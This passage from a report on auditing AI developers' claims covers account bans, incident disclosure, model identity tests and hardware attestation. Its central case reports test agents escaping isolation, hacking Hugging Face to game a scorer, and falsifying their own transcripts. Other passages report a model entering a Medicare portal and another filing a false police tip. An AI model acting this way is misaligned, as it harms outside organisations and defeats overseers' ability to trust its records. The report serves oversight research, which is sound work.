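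A novice working alone would probably take longer, but might not need a new account. Another account in the same report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and people who buy access this way leave the reseller to deal with the bans.

Some offenders reappear after a much longer gap. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a new ban on accounts linked to a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier.

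These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the companies. But we can't use them to estimate an average for k, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel and says they are not typical.

Other organisations can sometimes confirm part of a report, depending on what it discloses. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed a hacking operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency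 CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said readers still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would let those organisations check some of the findings, but it didn't help Beaumont or anyone else outside the group.

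Anthropic's September 2026 report publishes indicators for some operations. For a network of deceptive dating apps, it lists web domains, a network address and the names of the app packages. Researchers can look for these in their own data without Anthropic's help. The report's account of a Russian espionage campaign also overlaps with a report Microsoft published in July on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi.

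This kind of overlap supports the claim that an attack took place, but not the claim that Claude carried out a particular part of it. A security firm can find the malware on a victim's computer without being able to tell which model, if any, wrote it. Answering Easterly's questions requires transcripts, which only the developer and perhaps the attacker have. A security firm also can't confirm when the developer first noticed the activity, or whether it found all the accounts.

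Government statements can corroborate a company's claims if they draw on separate evidence. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* noted that, in the same week as Anthropic's report, three US agencies also accused Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models. If the agencies relied on data from the AI companies, the two accusations would not be independent.

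Influence operations are easier to examine from outside because they aim to reach the public. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that recruited people in Latin America, apparently without telling them about its Russian connections. Journalists can read what the centre published and interview the people it hired, but they have to rely on OpenAI for the claim that the centre's operators used ChatGPT.

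A report of a successful ban may also cover only part of an operation. The platform that Anthropic banned in May was later modified to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found that attackers increasingly used several models. No single company's records can show whether such an operation stopped or moved elsewhere.

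### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who later carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported about a week after the attack that OpenAI had confirmed the ban. OpenAI staff had considered telling the police but decided against it.

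O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it for violations and for a possible referral to the police. The reviewers did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who opened new accounts, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

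Until the shooting, this case would have looked like a success in OpenAI's statistics, because the company had detected a violation and banned the account. OpenAI didn't know about the second account, so an auditor who relied on the company's list of known repeat offenders would have missed it too.

What happened inside the company is disputed. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team overruled them. The letter does not mention such a recommendation. The reviewers' notes and messages from June 2025 could settle the question.

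In September 2026, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the article did not describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026) reported that the article's author was still seeking answers from OpenAI.

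OpenAI has since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. An outsider could test that statement by removing the names from the original account file, mixing it with similar cases, and giving them all to reviewers who apply the new criteria. OpenAI would have to supply the file.

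## Incident response and what outside investigators can check

A company's account of a breach is an operational claim with four parts: when the company noticed the breach, how far the damage went, what it repaired, and whom it told. Outsiders can't rerun the incident to check these, but some parts leave evidence outside the company. The victim has its own logs, and anyone who received a warning can confirm when it arrived. The date when the company first noticed the breach is harder to check.

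In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a test environment built to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The outside check that followed this containment failure is unusually well documented. The case is not evidence about account bans, because no customer misused a model, or about classifiers, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full hacking ability.

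### The attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's technical report describes how they left each other messages in a shared piece of software and reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

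Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent but did not know whose. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored online.

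The two companies then compared evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. It had also found an OpenAI hostname and the online storage account that the agents had used. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because each company found the matching details in its own records. OpenAI made the link public on July 21.

### When OpenAI noticed

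OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems, but its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier:

- On about May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it was not allowed to have.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
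- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared software. They traced the damage and took the software offline.
- On July 19, another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the link to Hugging Face.

OpenAI could truthfully give any of these dates, or July 20, as the day it noticed, depending on what counts as the thing noticed and whose knowledge counts. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. That admission is credible, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it missed no other signals.

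OpenAI's responders opened an incident on the evening of July 5 and had a rebuilt version of the software online less than six hours later, with the known route to administrator access blocked. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. By just after midnight on July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and they then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw. An outsider who retried the original attack on July 7 would have found it blocked and might have concluded that the repair had worked.

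The table sets OpenAI's account beside the evidence that other organisations hold.

| Part of the claim | What OpenAI reported | Evidence outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When it noticed | Alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19; link to Hugging Face found on July 20 | Hugging Face can date OpenAI's messages; JFrog, which makes the shared software, can date a report of a flaw on July 6 |
| How far the damage went | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems, a few outside accounts, and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face's logs cover its own systems; the damage inside OpenAI is recorded mainly by OpenAI |
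| What it repaired | Rebuilt systems, tighter network limits, wider monitoring, and a locked-away model | JFrog helped validate patches to its software |
| Whom it told | Hugging Face, JFrog, other affected parties and the public | Each recipient can confirm its own notice |

TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed around 17,600 of the attackers' actions from July 9 to July 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that Hugging Face's post-mortem included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely prose and left out the exact prompt it had given the agents.

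### Three investigators and seven questions

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

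They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in outline, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

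They agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. METR answered that it did, because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task tends to search widely for a way to cheat.

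The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had obtained the test answers legitimately. Press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate answers within hours of setting up the board. Outsiders could not have established this motive without the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face's logs do not contain.

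The agreement left out a good deal:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security compromise extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated
- whether its planned repairs would work

METR also did not examine the agents' use of message boards in training since May, or the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. So METR learned a lot about what the agents did, but it did not check any of the four parts of OpenAI's incident-response claim. A reader who knows only that "METR investigated the incident" could easily assume that it had checked them.

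OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers rather than reporting to the public.

Outsiders have since tested one of the repairs, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An investigator could check that by running the monitor on the saved transcripts, although a monitor improved after an incident may do better on that incident than on the next one. In October 2026 METR published a broader test, in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities.

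### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full board, but the board arrived late on the last day. The first draft included a warning that METR could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the data were.

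METR checked whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the message board. If they were, the agent that wrote each message should appear in the transcripts. During the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

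METR had asked for broader data on August 3 but had offered to go ahead without it, as long as its report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, explaining that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. After the investigators pointed out in the second draft that most of the relevant activity was probably missing, OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the rule was to include every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board's address.

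When METR repeated its test on the larger set, it could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, though a few of the links were only likely. One miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages whose authors were missing:

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.047

That fits METR's conclusion that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR estimated that it could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

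Other auditors could use the same method, comparing two systems' records of the same events to find gaps in each. But this misses events that neither system recorded. Agents also communicated outside the main board, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's estimate that such messages were a small share of the total.

The dataset grew only because OpenAI agreed. METR could not search the company's systems itself, and the agreement did not entitle it to a second or third visit. Had OpenAI declined, METR could have published its warning about missing data but would still have lacked the data. The third visit led to major revisions and to the discovery that some transcripts contained false information.

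### Honest company, false records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, agents had falsified tool output, making the transcript show something other than what a program returned when they ran it. In one example, a command that should have returned "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents aimed to use such falsification to fool the ExploitGym scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, described all the falsifications they saw as easy-to-notice tests.

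OpenAI told METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that this was untrue. But the systems under investigation had altered the records, whereas auditors usually worry that the company will select or alter them. Files can therefore be wrong even when a developer hands them over honestly and in full.

More skilful falsification would have been harder to find. METR looked for subtle or large-scale cases and found none, but could not rule them out. It also thought the agents were unlikely to have altered the message board, though they may have been able to. By July 19, the day before OpenAI made METR's copy, the agents had administrator access to the systems that stored the board.

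In an October post, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Companies could, for example, store a second copy of the logs somewhere the agents cannot write. Records kept by other organisations also help, since changing a transcript at OpenAI would not change Hugging Face's logs.

A related weakness was that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read in six days. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with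 a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been less likely to share the agents' blind spots, although the investigators would still have had to check its work. They thought a study of this size would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

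### The argument over the terms

Critics objected to how much control OpenAI had over the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that commentators asked why the investigators got only six days on site, and why OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face and excluded the agents' earlier escapes. Common Dreams, a US news site, quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The two want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR.

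METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent", noting that OpenAI had let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, made staff available during a busy period, and shared over a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR also stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Some of the redactions it noted were fairly minor. For example, METR's private report included over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others.

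But METR also acknowledged that its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction were affected by wanting to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. This supports the critics, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

METR is right that the public learned much more than it would have from OpenAI's report alone. But the critics' objection is still serious, because a voluntary investigation covers only what the company agrees to show investigators. The investigators had no mandate to examine the decisions not to stop the test on June 27 and to resume testing on July 7, which are probably the most awkward parts of the story for OpenAI. The value of the precedent also depends on what other companies copy. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR would have had a small, selected part of the evidence and would not have known about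 the falsified records.

### What METR asks for

METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions.

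The investigators would try to establish both what happened and why. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause. For that, METR wants outsiders to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or get the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
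- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

For a deeper study, researchers could train a model without parts of the original training data and see whether it behaves differently. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

OpenAI gave METR interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts for one week. METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would repeat the behaviour. The training process was outside the agreed scope, so METR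 could describe how the agents reasoned but not explain what caused the behaviour.

### Two slower disclosures

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI told it anything. In two other incidents from the same summer, the affected organisations learned what had happened much later, when the developer told them.

On June 18, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) pieced together the timeline from official statements and press reports. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier training and testing. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff read the email the next day and informed the country's cybersecurity agency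 on September 15.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The extent of the breach was also in dispute. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), Albanese said the model had written files to an internal server, but OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The government controls the server, so its forensic investigators can check it for the files without relying on OpenAI's logs.

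In the third incident, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to CBS News, Anthropic notified the police on October 7.

| Incident | Who detected it | When the affected organisation learned of the developer's role | Delay |
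|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from July 11 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | July 20 | 9 days |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, in mid-August | September 10 | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police, July 18 | Anthropic | October 7 | 81 days |

Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in both long delays the affected organisation did not know it had anything to ask about. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own system from July, but they needed Anthropic to tell them that an AI had written it. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website, but it did not name the site, so outsiders cannot ask the agency for its version.

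The affected organisations can confirm when the developers' messages arrived, so the total delays are fairly easy to check. It is much harder to check how much of OpenAI's 84-day delay came before it discovered the Medicare breach and how much came after. The first part, about two months, is based on OpenAI's own discovery date. Any legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would depend on that date too.

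## Whether the tested system is the one in service

An outsider's findings apply to the public only if users get the system that the outsider examined. The link between test and service can break in at least four ways:

- The developer releases a different checkpoint from the one it supplied. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI to say which checkpoint was final.
- The developer changes a classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request.
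- One route to the model skips the classifier, as Anthropic's contractor platforms did for eleven months.
- The service treats the tester's account differently from other accounts.

The tested system can differ from the one in service without any dishonesty. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider might send requests to another version of a model just because its servers are busy. A tester's account might also have an exemption that somebody forgot to remove.

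Resending the same borderline prompts is a fairly easy way to detect a changed threshold. Suppose a classifier blocks 190 of 200 prompts in June and 180 of the same 200 in July, with ten prompts going from blocked to allowed and none going the other way. If random variation were equally likely to push a prompt either way, ten changes in the same direction would happen only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5^10). But the result applies only to those prompts and the account used to send them.

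### Identifying a model from its answers

It is harder to tell whether the model itself has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and collects several answers to each prompt. The test then counts how many tokens match, position by position, between pairs of answers to the same prompt:

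D = (average matches between two answers from the service) + (average matches between two reference answers) − 2 × (average matches between one answer from each)

For example, two answers from the same source might share an average of 12 of 50 tokens, while an answer from the service and a reference answer share an average of only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources were the same model, D would be about zero. To check whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

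Gao and colleagues had the model continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each. Their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

It also detected, more than half the time, that someone had fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were not. If a developer retrained its model after an evaluation, the change might therefore be detectable in answers on unrelated subjects.

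In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints (individual models offered by particular companies) for less than $1 each. Eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of the Llama weights Meta had released. The test can't show whether a difference is deliberate or makes the model more dangerous.

### What defeats identity tests

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could try to hide a substitution by mixing, which means sending only some requests to a cheaper model so that the overall difference shrinks. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, try to avoid this by using test prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

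Cai and colleagues got better results by comparing log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible token, than by comparing text alone. But a provider can withhold these scores, and Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025.

Tests also have to allow for legitimate differences between providers. Providers choose different settings for randomness, penalise repeated words or add their own instructions, usually without saying so, and all of these change the answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted two earlier tests, including model equality testing, so that they would not flag such differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers.

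Their own method measures how unusual each answer would be for the claimed model. It first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, which probably comes from the provider's settings, and then counts the answers that still look very unusual. In one set of tests with short answers, it flagged a provider if it counted more than 7 such answers out of 200. If the provider uses another model for 10% of answers, about 20 of the 200 come from that model, but many of them look normal.

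In tests on 26 honest endpoints serving two open-weight models, the method wrongly flagged none of them more than 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The closest substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method's success against it depended on who ran that release. In tests with long answers, a quarter of them from the old release, the method caught the substitution 98% of the time when an outside company ran the old release, but only 7% when the model's own developer ran it.

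The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for closed models that compares a reseller's answers with those from a reference endpoint. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but a developer under suspicion would also control the reference endpoint.

An evaluator could instead save answers during the evaluation and compare them with the public service's answers after release. The saved answers would have to come from the final checkpoint with its normal safety training, because an unguarded version would probably answer differently from the released model even if the developer had not changed the model. Most evaluators who receive an unguarded version would therefore also need a copy of that final checkpoint.

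Passing an identity test is also weaker evidence than failing one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used model equality testing on three unofficial resellers and cautioned that a pass shows only that the answers matched on the samples tested. A model that behaved differently only on questions about viruses could pass a test based on Wikipedia extracts.

### Detecting a response to a different input

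A developer could also run the right model but report its response to a different input. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied whether an auditor could detect this. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that sort inputs with five numerical features into two classes. To manipulate a response, they replaced it with the classifier's response to a similar input that it had put in the other class with about the same confidence.

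The auditor was another neural network, which learned from about 1,050 of the classifiers and then judged responses from about 240 others. Goyal and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows approximate averages across different amounts of data and computing power. Each row adds to the access in the row above.

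| What the auditor can see | Gain in AUROC | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's final prediction | – | 0.50 |
| The raw score behind the prediction | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The last hidden layer, closest to the output | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| The middle hidden layer | Almost none | 0.64 |
| The first hidden layer, closest to the input | 0.05 | 0.69 |

An auditor that saw only predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it made. With more access, extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger auditor network rarely helped. The averages include auditors with only one query per classifier, so a well-resourced auditor would do better than 0.69.

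The results also depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues did not match the confidence of the two responses, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might also fake the hidden-layer values, although the researchers think this would be harder than changing a prediction.

These were tiny classifiers, and the auditor could learn from hundreds of models whose manipulated responses were already labelled, which nobody auditing a frontier model can do. In a separate experiment on lies from four large language models, detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other types.

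### What each kind of record adds

An outsider with access to a model's internals still relies on the developer to send the right ones. Technical records can reduce this reliance.

The simplest evidence that the tested system is the one in service is a log, which might record that a classifier with certain settings checked a certain request at 10:03. An outsider can search the log without relying on anyone's memory, but the developer can edit it.

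To make edits visible, the developer can use hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. Each new entry's hash can include the one before:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone deletes entry 500 from the log, the later hashes no longer match. A digital signature adds evidence that the holder of a particular secret key approved an entry. But a developer that controls both the log and the key could rewrite the entries, recalculate the hashes and sign everything again.

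If an outside organisation receives the latest hash of the log every hour, the developer can't change older entries without creating a mismatch with that organisation's copy. Public logs of website security certificates use a similar method. However, the outside organisation can't tell whether an entry was true when the developer wrote it.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it without detection. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0, the provider's logs get 1, signed and witnessed logs get 2, and records produced inside hardware that can prove what software it is running get 3.

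| Tampering | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its own record | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| An operator changes the log | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable |
| The provider rewrites the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable |
| The provider invents an entry before recording it | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable |
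| Someone compromises the protected hardware | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Real logs can fail to meet the assumptions of their grade. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents falsified tool output in their own transcripts, although grade 1 assumes that an agent can't alter the provider's logs undetected.

The protocol gives an audit two other grades from 0 to 3, one for who controls the auditor and one for how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit. The lowest of the three grades is the overall grade. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would get 1 at most, because it relied on OpenAI's own logs. Its use of an OpenAI model to read the transcripts would also count against it.

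The overall grade is only a rough guide. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often different audits would find faults, using assumed rather than measured probabilities. In the worst case, audits with an overall grade of 1 caught anywhere from none to 51.6% of the faults. They recommend publishing all three grades.

### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the procedure. The chip calculates a hash of the code and configuration loaded at startup. It adds a number that the outsider has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old statement, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The outsider then compares the hash with the hash of the software they approved.

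Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect a test result to the model that answers users:

1. The auditor loads the test, and the developer loads the encrypted model, into a protected area of a chip where neither can see the other's secrets.
2. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. A public log stores the statement.
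3. When the model goes into service in another protected area, the software there runs it only if its hash matches the one in the log.
4. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, its test score, the user's prompt and the answer.

With this design, anyone who checks the statements could rule out a swapped checkpoint. But the design also lets a developer test a quantized model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the two are similar enough. In the prototype, the quantized model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the same model scored 58.9% at higher precision and with a different context size. A gap like that could matter a good deal in a test for a dangerous capability.

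*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to safeguards. A publicly available guardrail, a filter for an agent's inputs and answers, runs in the protected area with the developer's private agent. The user gets a signed statement that the guardrail code processed the request and the answer. In the paper's tests, the check caught all 210 attempts to change the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer.

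The guardrail has to be public so that users can recognise its hash, but publishing it also lets attackers practise against it. A company that wanted to keep its classifier private could perhaps show it to an auditor, who would publish only the approved hash.

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular answer came from a fixed set of weights, without revealing the weights or requiring outsiders to trust the chip. The developer first commits to the weights, for example by publishing their hash, and then generates a mathematical proof that they produced the answer. The obstacle is that generating the proof takes a lot of computation.

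| Method | Reported cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity test | Under $1 for Gao and colleagues; under $0.16 plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics chip for Mei and colleagues | Usable now, most easily with open weights |
| Signed and witnessed logs | Checking time grows in proportion to the number of records | Long established for website certificates |
| Attested guardrail | 25–38% slower; 18.5 times the hourly price of a basic server | Working demonstration in a chat app |
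| Attested audit | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip | Prototype with an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Orders of magnitude slower than attestation | Not ready for frontier models |

The attested audit was expensive mainly because it ran on general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on compatible graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal price. The guardrail figures exclude the overhead of running large models in protected hardware, because Jin and colleagues ran those models on outside services.

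### What a valid proof leaves open

An attestation shows that particular code processed a particular request, but not that the code works well. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and only 59% of its flags were correct. Every harmful answer it missed could have come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

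In one demonstration, the attested code sent text to an outside service that ran Llama Guard 3. The signed statement can show that the code contacted that service but not which model the service used. To confirm that, a user would still have to test the model's identity through an interface.

Software can also run with different settings than its name suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, without any warning, and attesting the package would not have revealed this. Attestations can also be forged. *Crossroads* (2026), a paper on moving assets between blockchains, notes that researchers have found attacks that make this possible on protected hardware now in use.

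A record can be authentic and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checks web pages for changes and had to exclude 82 web addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly the size limit. The company could have signed and attested those readings correctly, even though they covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why.

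Coverage is especially hard to prove for misuse. If Anthropic had attached proofs to its customers' traffic, they would all have been valid even while contractors' requests bypassed the biology classifiers. A business customer might reject an answer that came without a proof, but someone seeking help with a weapon would accept it. An outsider would need to compare the number of proofs with an independent count of all the model's answers to detect the gap. That count would have to include answers from every copy of the weights, because the developer can run another copy on ordinary hardware.

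## Audits of a developer's records and practices

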